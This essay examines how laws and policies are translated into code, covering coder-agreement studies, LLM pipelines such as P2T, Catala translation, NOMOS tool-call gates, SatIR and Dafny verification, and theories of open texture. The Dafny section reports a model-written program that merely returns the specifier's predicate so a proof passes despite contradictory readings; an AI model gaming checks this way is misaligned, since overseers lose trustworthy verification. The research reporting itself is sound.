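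In the first week, the coders worked alone on sections 40, 41, 41A and 42. These exempt "fair dealing" with a protected work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. The coders' files were on average 4.27% similar. In the second week, the three coders first met for two hours and drafted a single file of key terms. They then worked alone again on sections 31, 32 and 36, which set out what copyright covers and what infringes it. Average similarity rose to 57.64%.

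Much of the first week's disagreement was probably about names. If one coder writes "dealing_for_research" and another writes "purpose_is_research", their files differ even if the rules give the same answer in every case. Agreeing on names is still worth two hours, because a conclusion from one coder's file can serve as a condition in another's only if both use the same name for it. A team that wants to encode a whole Act will eventually need shared names.

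The comparison between the weeks is rough. There were only three coders, they had another week of practice, and the team had changed the provisions to keep them from becoming too familiar with the text. The similarity score also doesn't measure accuracy. If the shared file defines a term wrongly, all three coders repeat the mistake and the score goes up.

Even with shared terms, the coders interpreted the law differently. The team traces the difficulties to vague words, ambiguous syntax, lists that are not exhaustive, overlaps between provisions, and facts that nobody can know in advance. Two of these occur in the invented MRI policy. Its syntax is ambiguous because it covers patients with "a warning sign of serious disease or nerve damage", which could mean a warning sign of either condition, or could require either a warning sign of disease or actual nerve damage, which is harder to show.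 Patient B's weakening leg meets the condition on the first reading but perhaps not on the second. The policy also involves a list that may not be exhaustive. The programmer who listed four warning signs treated her list as complete, a common mistake with statutory definitions that only say what a term "includes".

For these problems the team proposes a second review, separate from the technical one, in which lawyers check the encoded rule against the meaning a court would give the provision. Australian courts consider a provision's text, context and purpose. The lawyers may have to consult decided cases and definitions elsewhere in the Act, but no reviewer can determine facts that don't exist yet.

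The 4.27% may be a poor estimate for clearer rules, such as a table of customs duties, because the provisions chosen were already open to dispute. People disagreed about whether a use of someone's work is "fair" long before anybody tried to encode it, and the team told the coders to leave out case law, where courts have settled some of those disagreements. But clear rules don't necessarily produce uniform code. Nobody disputes what 55 miles per hour means, and the West Point students' code still diverged once they had to apply the limit to a kind of data that lawmakers had not planned for.

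### Adding a lawyer to the team

The usual advice for preventing such errors is to encode only clear laws and to put a lawyer on the development team. The first recommendation draws heavily on Surden, who argues that a law suits computers to the extent that officials' choices are constrained enough to be predictable, as they are in most of personal income tax. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observe in *Code-ifying the Law* that neither recommendation had been properly tested, so they watched teams at work.

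Researchers gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code that has both clear-cut and open-ended parts. Each team had to build a tool that tells members of the public how the law applies to the circumstances they enter. Five teams consisted of one computer scientist, four of two computer scientists, and six of a computer scientist and a legal expert. The computer scientists were advanced students with web programming experience, and the legal experts were upper-level law students. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, along with conversations, messages and successive versions of the code.

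The lawyers helped less than the usual advice suggests. Even the mixed teams produced tools that mostly gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is. The participants didn't notice the errors and were overconfident in their tools, especially the computer scientists.

Escher and colleagues attribute this to two habits of reasoning. Computer scientists learn to work within a fixed set of rules and set aside anything outside it, while lawyers learn to weigh economic, moral and political considerations as well. For example, someone who reasons only from a contract's wording would enforce every clause that forbids an employee from joining a competitor, but someone who also considers competition and workers' welfare might release some employees. The teams had no method for combining the two approaches, so communication broke down even when a lawyer was present.

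This was a small qualitative study of students working on one statute, so it can't show how often professional teams fail. Escher and colleagues argue that the conditions are realistic, because people without interdisciplinary training build many legal tools on short deadlines.

 

The result counts against adding a lawyer and hoping for the best. It counts less against the structured joint work that Catala's designers recommend.

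If the mistakes had been random, about half of the tools would have been too lenient. The direction of the errors matters because excessive strictness is harder to discover than excessive leniency. A debtor who is wrongly told that the law offers no help may give up, and then no court sees the case.

### The "beggars" question in Colorado

Public agencies have put mistranslated rules into use. The Colorado Benefits Management System asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues report that the word appears in no legal text or supplementary administrative material. The coders in the copyright experiment, by contrast, disagreed about words that were in the Act.

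Public-benefits systems outside Colorado also contained erroneous rules. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers embedded such rules more often by mistake or inattention than by design. Some systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation and lacked audit trails that could have helped to show why, so claimants had little information with which to challenge the result.

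Catala's layout would make an invented condition easier to spot, since the code for it would have no paragraph of law above it. A type checker would not help, because "beggar" is a valid yes-or-no field.

### Italian law in defeasible logic

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic results in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*. They conclude that legal coding is reliable, with few errors and quick corrections. They taught 30 people, 23 of them jurists, the basics of deontic defeasible logic at a workshop. The 14 who coded a trial exercise accurately went on to the main experiment, where each encoded seven texts from Italian criminal and private law, between 673 and 2,344 characters long.

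The coders then exchanged their work, received feedback and made corrections. Next they encoded short stories about people the laws might apply to, and five technology experts ran the stories against the encoded laws. The average error rate was 6%.

That figure comes from a favourable case, because more than half of the recruits had already dropped out and the rest had corrected their work before the tests. Cristani and colleagues also acknowledge that the same people encoded both the laws and the stories, and that separate groups would probably have made more errors. The error rate also doesn't measure whether two coders wrote the same rules. The paper does report that all the coders agreed on one point, classifying a telephone purchase of kitchen knives as a sale.

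The experiment is more informative about how long encoding takes. Coders averaged about four seconds per character, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters, and the slowest needed just under three hours. (The paper gives 3 hours 57 minutes, but its rate of 5.91 seconds per character works out to 2 hours 57 minutes.) At the average rate, the Italian Criminal Code would take about 485 hours to encode, or 2,813 hours including preparing test cases and testing.

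One of the paper's own examples contains both a slip that a checker could catch and an error that it would miss. Article 575 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who causes a person's death with "no less than twenty-one years" in prison. One coder's version, in slightly simplified notation, reads:

```
                   ⇒ (duty)  not death ⊗ basic_punishment
basic_punishement  ⇒  imprisonment := 21 years
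```

The top line imposes a duty not to cause death and makes the basic punishment due if someone does. The bottom line is meant to define that punishment, but the name has an extra "e". If the code had the same typo as the printed paper, the bottom line would never apply. A language that requires coders to declare their terms, as Turnip does, would reject the undeclared name.

The other error is that the code turns the article's minimum term into a fixed one, so a judge following the code could never impose 25 years. Both are durations, so the type is correct. The workshop's guidelines present this example as the way to translate such a sentence, so two coders who followed them would agree on the same wrong translation.

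Testing can also miss an error, as one test story shows. Mario poisons his brother Alberto with arsenic after Alberto has abused him for years. The coder recorded that Mario bought the arsenic, which the printed story does not mention, and wrote a rule that buying and using it amount to premeditation. A court might well want more evidence. But poisoning alone carries life imprisonment under the article's exceptions, so the program returns the expected sentence whether or not the premeditation rule is right.

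### Which disagreements could a type checker catch?

A type checker can enforce consistent names. If a team agrees on a list of terms and the language rejects any others, a coder who invents a synonym or misspells a term gets an error at once. The Australian coders in effect wrote such a list by hand at their meeting. That list probably accounts for a good part of the rise in similarity, but disagreements about names matter least in law.

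More specific types would catch a little more. If the type for a prison sentence required a minimum and a maximum, the coder of Article 575 could not have entered 21 years alone. If readings and offences had different types, a West Point student could not have counted readings as offences without first writing a function to convert one into the other. Writing that function would have made the student notice the choice, though the checker would have accepted any function of the right type. Whoever designs these types must also already know that sentences come in ranges and that a reading is not an offence.

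The remaining disagreements are between well-typed programs. They include the number of tickets for one stretch of speeding, the tolerance, the overly strict bankruptcy rules and the question about beggars. Dependent types would not settle them either. A proof can show that a program matches a formal definition of an offence, but the students would then have disagreed about the definition.

An agency could still use such disagreements by having two people encode the same law separately and then having a solver search for a case on which the programs differ, as Cedar's tools do with two versions of a policy. The programs in the top two rows of the speeding table differ on two consecutive readings of 56, for which one issues two tickets and the other issues one. An official with the authority to interpret the law could decide that case without reading any code. The coders would first have to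 agree on names for the facts, so that the solver could compare the programs, but they would not have to agree on the rules.

At roughly two hours a page, encoding a law twice looks practical for rules that affect many people. But the method misses any error that both coders make, and the Michigan teams' results suggest that such errors are common. If both programmers read the bankruptcy statute too strictly in the same way, the solver will report that their programs agree.

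## Can language models translate written rules into checkable code?

At two hours a page, a person needs months to encode a large body of law, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called P2T ("policy to tests") that processed four long policy documents for about $20. Each document took between half an hour and three hours, whereas an experienced person, according to the paper, needs five to eight minutes for each rule. Speed and price are therefore no longer much of an obstacle, and models can usually produce code that compiles if they have enough examples to learn from. Checking that the code means what the text means is much harder, and several recent experiments show how code can pass a formal check even when its meaning differs from the text's.

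### The usual pipeline

Most systems of this kind follow similar steps, though not always in the same order. The table shows which errors each step removes and gives an example, from the insurer's fictional MRI policy, of an error that could remain.

| Step | Errors it removes | An error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into clauses | Rules made out of headings and boilerplate | "Without improvement" ends up in another clause and disappears |
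| Have a model write each rule in a fixed format | Missing or invented fields | "At least six weeks" becomes "more than six weeks" |
| Type-check or compile | Misspelt names, a number compared with a word | 60 instead of 6 |
| Have a model repair the rejected rules | The faults the checker reported | The repair deletes the condition that caused the fault |
| Search for contradictions with a solver | Rules that conflict or can never apply | A consistent set of rules that omits nerve damage |
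| Run examples | Wrong answers on those examples | Wrong answers on other cases |

Even the first step, splitting the document, affects meaning. Datla and colleagues tried single sentences, overlapping groups of sentences, and paragraphs, and found that paragraphs worked best. Single sentences produced incomplete rules when a qualifier was in an adjacent sentence, and overlapping groups led the model to repeat rules.

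Using a language model to repair extracted rules has mixed effects. In P2T, one model call criticises each rule and another makes small corrections. The evaluation scored each field from 0 to 1 for its similarity to rules that people had extracted from the same passages. Repair raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.39 with GPT-5-mini and from 0.25 to 0.29 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, however, the score for the requirement field, which states what the rule requires someone to do, fell from 0.40 to 0.27.

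P2T also merges rules that appear to mean the same thing, which can remove a duty. The P2T paper gives an example from the EU AI Act's conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. One extracted rule required providers to verify and document that other data would not suffice. Another required them to ensure that their records of processing state why the sensitive data were necessary. P2T merged the two into a single obligation. But a provider could do the verification, file the result elsewhere, and leave the reason out of its records of processing. A type checker can't detect this omission because the rule requiring the reason is no longer among the rules it checks.

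### Finding rules and understanding them

The four documents were parts of the EU AI Act, a US government framework for managing AI risk, the US health-privacy rule and Microsoft's internal AI standard. P2T extracted 475 rules from them, or 385 after merging. (The paper's totals, 522 and 427, apparently include a fifth document that its table leaves out.)

P2T was fairly good at finding the passages that contain rules, with F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.84 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the right passages that a system finds with the share of its finds that are right. The contents of the rules matched the human versions much less well, with average field similarities between 0.24 and 0.30. A language model assigned many of these similarity scores, and different wording could lower them, so they don't measure the share of rules that were correct. Still, they don't support the paper's claim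 that the generated rules "closely match strong human baselines". Human annotators also agreed more about where the rules were than about whom the rules bind or what harm they address.

The team then turned three of the health-privacy rules into guardrails for a chatbot. On 60 prompts, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%. A language model scored each answer against a description of the rule, so the result mostly shows that the guardrails enforced the rules as written and provides little evidence about whether those rules express the law.

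### French law into Catala

Catala is a harder target because a model must write a program in a language that barely appears in its training data. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) collected 591 provisions of French law on housing and family benefits, inheritance and income tax, which lawyers and programmers had already translated into Catala. They used 416 for training, 86 for tuning and 89 for testing. The model received each provision with human-written declarations of the types and terms it would need, so people had already done part of the interpretation.

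GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid Catala for 2.2% of the test provisions when given no examples and for 88.8% when given 16 in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller open model trained on 416 provisions, did best, producing valid syntax 93.3% of the time. Its code scored 61.2% on CodeBLEU, a measure of resemblance to a reference program.

Nobody ran the generated programs to check what they computed. Valid syntax means only that the code follows Catala's grammar, which is a weaker test than type checking. Resemblance to the reference program doesn't establish correctness either. One program applied a rule up to and including 30 April 2023, while the reference applied it before 1 May, and the difference in wording lowered the score even though the two are equivalent.

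A more important difference is in a provision on housing benefit in the overseas territories. The reference applied a figure from 1 January 2023 until the end of September, while the model's code applied it until 31 December. Both end dates have the right type. If the program contained a newer figure from October with the same priority, Catala would report a conflict in November, when both would apply. If there were no newer figure, the program would keep using the old one without warning.

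Several of the printed errors are partly due to the task, because they involve dates that are not in the provision. The human translators evidently got those dates from elsewhere in the law, while the model's dates were guesses. In another example, the model dropped an exception beginning "except in the case of" and added a date condition. Lorenzo and colleagues suggest that the code often needs only moderate edits, but they don't claim that it is usable without them. That seems right, and it makes these models more useful as assistants to the pairs of lawyers and programmers who write Catala than as replacements for them.

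### Rules that could never work

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a gate enforces a model's rules exactly as written. Its compiler, also called NOMOS, turns a company's written policy into rules that block an AI agent's tool calls. People first list named predicates, such as "the user has confirmed", and record which tools can make each one true. A language model, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, then matches clauses of the policy to predicates and tools. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the runs.

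Before that vote, ordinary code checks every candidate rule. One clause in a shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that look up and authenticate users, so every conversation would have been stuck from the start. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. Other candidates required the user's confirmation before looking up a flight, or checked information that the tool never receives.

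Such defects were common. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. In a separate run without checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. A larger commercial model also produced defective rules, so the checks are still needed with a better model. They take little compute because they need no solver or prover.

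Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't establish that a predicate means what the clause means. In one example, a telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. The rule passed every static check. The team caught the error by replaying the rules over recordings of the agent working without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

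Replay works well when a rule is wrong nearly every time it applies, but it is less useful when a rule is wrong in only a few cases. For example, the compiler attached the airline's clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" to the tool that updates a reservation's flights. Agents also use that tool to change the cabin, which the policy allows for basic-economy passengers who keep the same flights. The replay test did not flag the rule, but the refusals the team reviewed included at least four legitimate upgrades.

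To measure the gate's effect without the circularity in LEANGUARD's headline result, the team replayed a separate, hand-written set of rules over the agents' conversations. By this measure, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The fall is probably real, but the hand-written rules contained the same mistake about cabins as the compiled rules. They flagged as violations all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused in the airline replay, including those refused wrongly.

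### When two formalisations agree

Programmers often seek more assurance by having one model write a specification and another write a program, then proving that the program meets the specification. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tests how much assurance such a proof gives, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the entry requirements of 96 clinical trials. These requirements make a good test because many are simple numerical limits on things like age and body-mass index.

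One model, the Specifier, reads a trial's requirements and writes a predicate for eligibility. A second, the Implementer, reads the same text separately and writes a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. Dafny then tries to prove that the predicate and the program give the same answer for every possible patient. If the text were the MRI policy and one model wrote "weeks >= 6" while the other wrote "weeks > 6", the proof would fail because the two conditions give different answers for a patient with exactly six weeks of treatment.

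In an earlier design, Maji had given both models the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. The proof succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. As he points out, this was no evidence of a correct reading, because the models had never been in a position to disagree. Once each model had to read the text for itself, agreement was much rarer:

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | One missed a criterion | Contradicted each other |
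|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

In each disagreement, Dafny rejected the program, so the figures measure how often a proof fails when the specification and the program come from separate readings, not how often two verified programs disagree. Proofs failed more often for longer requirements. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the specification and the program, the two agreed on 78.6% of documents with one to three numerical conditions, but on only 2 of the 13 documents with eight or more.

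Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions, as it did among the West Point students, because Maji told the Specifier to read literally and the Implementer to consider what the trial's designers intended. The results therefore don't show that a model misreads two trials in five. Swapping the two smaller models also changed which one read literally, so it's impossible to tell why the swap had such a large effect. Because no expert decided what each trial required, the study can't show which reading was right.

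The successful proofs are more troubling than the failed ones. In one trial, the Specifier had found limits on age and body-mass index. The Implementer found no numerical limits at all, and wrote as much in a comment. Its program, slightly shortened, was:

```
method CheckEligibility(age, bmi) returns (eligible)
    ensures eligible == MatchSpec(age, bmi)
{
    eligible := MatchSpec(age, bmi);
}
```

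MatchSpec is the Specifier's predicate, and the "ensures" line requires Dafny to prove that the program's answer equals the predicate's. The program satisfies this by calling the predicate and returning its result, so the proof would still be valid if MatchSpec admitted only patients aged 200. Dafny reported success even though the two readings had contradicted each other.

Maji caught this with a simple search for the predicate's name inside the program, which lowered the agreement rate for this pair of models from 14.3% to 13.2%. He found only one such case, so it doesn't show that models do this often. He also notes that the search would have missed a less direct copy.

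A second audit altered each agreed specification, for instance by shifting a limit, and checked that the proof then failed. It found a trial for which both models had produced the same conditions, which no patient could meet. The proof had still succeeded, because a program that rejects every patient matches a predicate that no patient satisfies.

### A separate check for meaning

Some systems add a step after type checking that compares each formal rule with its source text. SatIR, for example, matches patients with clinical trials (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, *SATIR*, 2026). It uses language models to translate a trial's requirements into constraints for an SMT solver, typically about 360 lines per trial. The parser handles one requirement at a time and keeps the resulting code only if it passes checks for correct syntax and types, consistency with the code so far, and faithfulness to the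 text.

The faithfulness check covers polarity, qualifiers and the use of variables. Suppose a trial excludes anyone who has had type 2 diabetes within the past five years. The correct constraint is "not diabetes_past_5_years". Leaving out "not" reverses the polarity, so the trial accepts only the people it meant to exclude. Writing "not diabetes_ever" loses the qualifier and turns away a patient whose diabetes ended ten years ago. Using a variable for a family history of diabetes tests the wrong fact. All three wrong constraints are well-typed yes-or-no conditions and need not contradict the rest of the program.

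Checking whether a translation is faithful to the English requires judgment, so it can't give the kind of guarantee that type checking does. SatIR's results show the difference. Zhou and colleagues prove that their database search finds every trial whose formal constraints the patient satisfies, which they call 100% recall. On a benchmark of 59 synthetic patients and 3,621 trials, with GPT-5 judging which trials were suitable, SatIR found 92–94% of the suitable trials that any of the tested systems had found, compared with 54–70% for the best rival. The proof covers the formulas, not the text they came from, so the shortfall from 100% isn't a flaw in it.

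The team examined 74 suitable matches that the rival had found and SatIR had missed. Of these, 17 were doubtful and 57 were clear failures. SatIR had mistranslated the patient's record in 14 of the clear failures and the trial's requirements in 13, so the checks missed some errors of meaning. SatIR is still a large improvement on searching by similarity of wording, and people can inspect a wrong constraint more easily than a wrong similarity score.

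SatIR also drops a requirement from the search if the database can't express it safely. A patient may then see a trial she isn't eligible for, but she won't miss any that she could join. This works because showing her an unsuitable trial is a much less serious mistake than hiding a suitable one, and a later step can correct it.

### Bracketing an ambiguous sentence

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, base a general method on this one-sidedness. They look for two formulas rather than a single correct translation of a sentence. One is strict enough to be sufficient, so anything that satisfies it also satisfies the sentence. The other is loose enough to be necessary, so anything that satisfies the sentence also satisfies it. Cases that satisfy the second formula but not the first are in dispute.

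Their example is a rule from Amazon's cloud service requiring that all methods in an "API Gateway stage" have logging enabled. A stage is a published version of a web service, and its methods are the operations it offers. The rule doesn't mention stages that have no methods. Write M for "the stage has at least one method" and L for "every method it has is logged". The procedure then runs as follows:

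1. A language model writes ten candidate formulas. A solver sorts them into four groups of equivalent formulas. Three candidates say M ∧ L (there are methods, and all are logged), and four say M → L (if there are methods, all are logged).
2. The solver arranges the groups by strength in a diagram called an entailment graph. M ∧ L is stronger than M → L, because every stage that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but not the other way round.
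3. Starting from the strongest formula, the program considers moving to a weaker one. The solver works out which extra stages M → L would admit, and the answer is those with no methods. A language model then decides whether such stages certainly comply with the rule. Nothing in the text says so, and the search stops at M ∧ L, the sufficient reading.
4. Starting from the weakest formula, the program considers moving to a stronger one. M ∧ L would add the claim that the stage has at least one method. The language model decides whether the rule guarantees this. It doesn't, so this search stops at M → L, the necessary reading.
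5. The solver computes what satisfies the necessary reading but not the sufficient one: (M → L) ∧ ¬(M ∧ L), which simplifies to ¬M.

The remaining disagreement is only over stages with no methods. A person can now resolve it by deciding whether such a stage complies, without comparing ten formulas. According to Acar and Goldweber, Amazon treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation, so the strict reading was intended. Choosing the most common formula would have given the wrong answer, by four votes to three.

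Background information about a sentence can widen or close the gap between the results of the two searches. In another example, all requests to a payment service must be "authenticated". If the model is also told that the service must follow the card industry's security standard, both searches end at the same formula, which requires a security certificate and a signed token authorising payments. If it is told only that the service needs two independent layers of protection, a certificate combined with either a token or a list of approved network addresses is sufficient. Only the certificate is necessary, which leaves open whether some other second layer would do.

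Acar and Goldweber prove, with proofs checked in Lean, that the sufficient formula is safe to enforce if every "yes" from the language model in step 3 is correct. A wrong "no" only makes the formula stricter than necessary. This is an advantage over asking a model whether a whole formula is right, but the guarantee still depends on the model interpreting English correctly.

In the main experiment, all ten candidates were equivalent for 44 of 64 cloud rules. On the other 20, an expert found the method's choice safe every time, while choosing the largest group was unsafe in 5 cases. Asking the same model about each whole formula, without the graph, was also unsafe in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in another 6. In a larger test on 152 statements, the method made at least three unsafe choices, and the true number could be higher because people inspected only the cases that a language model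 had flagged. A solver also checked the model's "yes" answers against the expert's formulas. It could decide 23 of them, and 22 were right.

The 44 rules on which all candidates agreed could also be mistranslated. If the model misreads a rule the same way ten times, the graph contains one formula and no dispute. In theory, the search would still test that formula against the sentence, but the team's program skips this test and assumes that the strongest candidates are sufficient. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, answered the questions and flagged the suspicious cases, so one misreading could pass through every stage.

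The method suits patient B's case well because the MRI policy's phrase about warning signs can be read strictly, as requiring established nerve damage, or loosely, as requiring only a sign of it. If established damage always produces some sign, anyone who meets the strict reading also meets the loose one. The two readings then give different results only for patients who have a sign of nerve damage but no established damage and no sign of disease. B is one of them, since B's leg is growing weaker but nobody has tested B's nerves yet.

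The strict reading is "safe to enforce" only in the sense that an insurer using it for approvals would never approve a scan that the policy excludes. The insurer would also refuse B, who may well be covered. To protect patients as well, it would need both formulas. Its software could approve anyone who meets the strict reading, refuse anyone who fails even the loose one and has not completed six weeks of treatment, and leave B's request to a person.

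## Why can a checker not tell what a legal term means?

Type checkers missed most of the errors of meaning in these experiments. More powerful tools of the same kind would miss them too, because a formal check depends on where a term appears in a policy, and a term's meaning can change completely while it stays in the same places.

### Renaming a predicate

Suppose the insurer adopts a second policy, which covers any treatment that is medically necessary as long as the patient's cover has not lapsed. (Medical necessity is the standard by which a health insurer decides whether it must pay for a treatment.) A programmer encodes it like this:

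```
record Request
    medically_necessary : yes or no
    cover_lapsed        : yes or no

approve(r) = r.medically_necessary and not r.cover_lapsed
```

She then replaces "medically_necessary" with "left_handed" everywhere, including in the stored records and in anything she has proved about the policy:

```
record Request
    left_handed  : yes or no
    cover_lapsed : yes or no

approve(r) = r.left_handed and not r.cover_lapsed
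```

Let P be the policy, r a record, and ρ(x) whatever x becomes after the renaming. Then:

- Every expression in ρ(P) has the same type as the matching expression in P, so the type checker accepts both policies or neither.
- If a proof establishes some property of P, the renamed proof establishes the renamed property of ρ(P).
- P(r) = ρ(P)(ρ(r)), so every decision that complied with the first policy complies with the second.

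This works because a checker does only two things with a name that a programmer has chosen. It looks up the type declared for the name, and it tests whether two names are the same. Each step of the original check therefore has a matching step in the renamed one. (The new name must not already belong to another field, or two different names would become the same.)

All the formal results are the same for both policies, even though in English the second one pays for the treatment of left-handed people. So none of the results depends on the difference between "medically necessary" and "left-handed". The same argument works for any other yes-or-no condition.

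Something outside the system, in this case the doctor who fills in the form, has to link the predicate to patients. If the form said "left-handed" instead of "medically necessary", the doctor would answer a different question. Language models also respond to the words, though the one in NOMOS sometimes misread them.

A programmer could rename the field "weeks_of_treatment" to "weeks_since_haircut", and the proof that eight weeks is at least six would still hold. The programmer can't rename ">=" or "and" in the same way, because the policy language fixes what they do, so the proof does establish a fact about numbers.

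Formal checks are still useful. If the insurer proves that nobody with lapsed cover gets an approval, that proof holds however the insurer, a doctor or a court interprets medical necessity, so the insurer doesn't have to redo it when the interpretation changes.

Further rules can capture part of a term's meaning. Suppose four patients apply for a scan. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer yes or no to whether the scan is medically necessary for each of them. If the insurer adds that no scan is medically necessary unless a doctor ordered it, and one applicant has no order, 8 ways remain. If it adds that a scan is medically necessary for anyone who has lost bladder control, and this is true of one of the other three, 4 remain. "Left-handed" would then be a wrong interpretation of "medically necessary" if the applicant without an order were left-handed. But the new rules exclude it only because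 people already understand "ordered by a doctor" and "lost bladder control". The checker would give the same results if those terms had other names too.

### Proofs about a model of the world

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar argument about military software in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The paper opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, something the system's designers had not predicted. The people assessing the threat thought an attack very unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and the United States did not strike back.

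According to Smith, every program relies on a model, a description that includes only some features of the world. Programmers write the program and its specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that the program and the specification agree. Smith would prefer to call this "relative consistency", because the proof doesn't compare either of them with the world.

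His example is a program that splits a number into factors. Its specification is to find, given C, numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14, and expects 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. If she adds that neither number may be 1, the program can answer −1 and −14. Both answers satisfy the specification as written. In the dependently typed version of the MRI program, the type Covered(r) is the specification, so the insurer could attach a valid proof to patient B's refusal.

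Testing may not reveal what a model leaves out. Smith points out that a simulation is also built from a model, so it tests only whether the program matches the model. The test stories that the coders wrote in the Italian coding experiment had the same weakness. Using a program on real cases does test the model, but only if someone discovers the mistakes.

Smith also argued that programs were too long for provers, which in 1985 could handle only a few hundred lines. That limit is out of date, but his argument about models doesn't depend on it. He accepted that models fit some areas much better than others, and gave warehouse inventories and the flight paths of landing aircraft as relatively easy cases. Access control is mostly a relatively easy case too, but deciding whether a patient needs a treatment involves far more than a fixed list of objects and properties.

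### How programmers agree on meanings

Programming languages get their meanings from people, as legal terms do, so lawyers could not remove that dependence by imitating them. *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (Grimmelmann, 2023) discusses the expression 2 ** 3, which gives 8 in the programming language Python. Anyone can edit their own copy of Python so that the two asterisks mean multiplication, which gives 6. The edited copy is wrong only because Python's users have agreed on what counts as Python. Programmers express such agreements through written descriptions, mathematical definitions, test cases and reference implementations, which are versions of a language that its users treat as authoritative.

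Grimmelmann distinguishes what a program does on a particular machine, what it would do on a machine that followed the language's specification, and what it would do if it had no bugs. What counts as a bug depends on what reasonable programmers and users would expect. The MRI program refuses B even on a machine that works perfectly. Calling that refusal a bug requires comparing the code with the written policy.

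In a reply published with the essay, the computer scientist Marieke Huisman objects that a program already has a well-defined meaning, which is its formal semantics. This is a mathematical description of the program's behaviour, and any other account has to agree with it. Her objection describes well how computer scientists work when a language has a formal semantics, but it doesn't refute Grimmelmann, because programmers still had to agree to treat the semantics as authoritative.

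When Grimmelmann teaches Python, he has every student use the same version in the first week so that they all see the same results. Nobody can give patients and insurers a reference version of "medically necessary" in the same way. They disagree about the term when health or money is at stake, and a court may not decide who was right until years later. A term that depends on convention can still be certain, but many legal terms are not, because people have not agreed on a procedure that gives the answer in advance.

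### Gold, mothers and vehicles in the park

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most terms describing the world have what he called open texture: no procedure for deciding whether the term applies could cover every possible case. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of P nor any other fact determines whether P applies. Waismann's example is a substance that looks like gold and passes all the chemical tests for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation. Established use doesn't determine whether this substance is gold, because people have never had to decide.

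Some gaps in a word's meaning also occur in real life. Shapiro and Roberts quote a dictionary entry by Simon Blackburn on the word "mother". Medical technology has made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the pregnancy and a third to raise the child, and the word's meaning doesn't determine which of them is the "real" mother. A program with a field for a child's mother would accept any of the three names and still give answers about nationality or benefits.

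The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied Waismann's term to legal rules. In his best-known example, from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Harvard's online guide *legal theory* quotes his explanation that general words have "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases".

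Lon Fuller replied with a different kind of case, which Schauer (2008) describes. A group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep out a memorial. This case is worse for a program than the bicycle. A clerk who is unsure about the bicycle may ask someone, but has no reason to hesitate before recording the truck as a vehicle, and the program then forbids the memorial.

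According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Hart accepted that some applications of a law are unclear but denied that this makes the law as indeterminate as the sceptics of his day claimed. That seems right, and it is why automation works at all. A gate at the park entrance could turn away cars all day without anyone having to debate what the rule means.

Open texture is easy to confuse with other reasons a term may not settle a case. The examples come from the MRI policy, except the last, which is a clause the insurer might add.

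| Problem | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "A warning sign of serious disease or nerve damage" has two readings | Choosing a reading |
| Vagueness | The patient's pain has eased slightly; has the patient "improved"? | Setting a cut-off |
| Open texture | An app invented after the policy guides the patient's exercises; is this "physiotherapy"? | Deciding the new case when it arises |
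| Delegation | The medical director may approve a scan "in special circumstances" | The director's decision |

Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts show how a rule can remedy the vagueness of "tall" with an agreement to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, nobody knows where to add a rule until a case comes up that the existing rules don't settle. Shapiro and Roberts don't decide whether open texture is ultimately a kind of vagueness, and programmers don't have to decide either.

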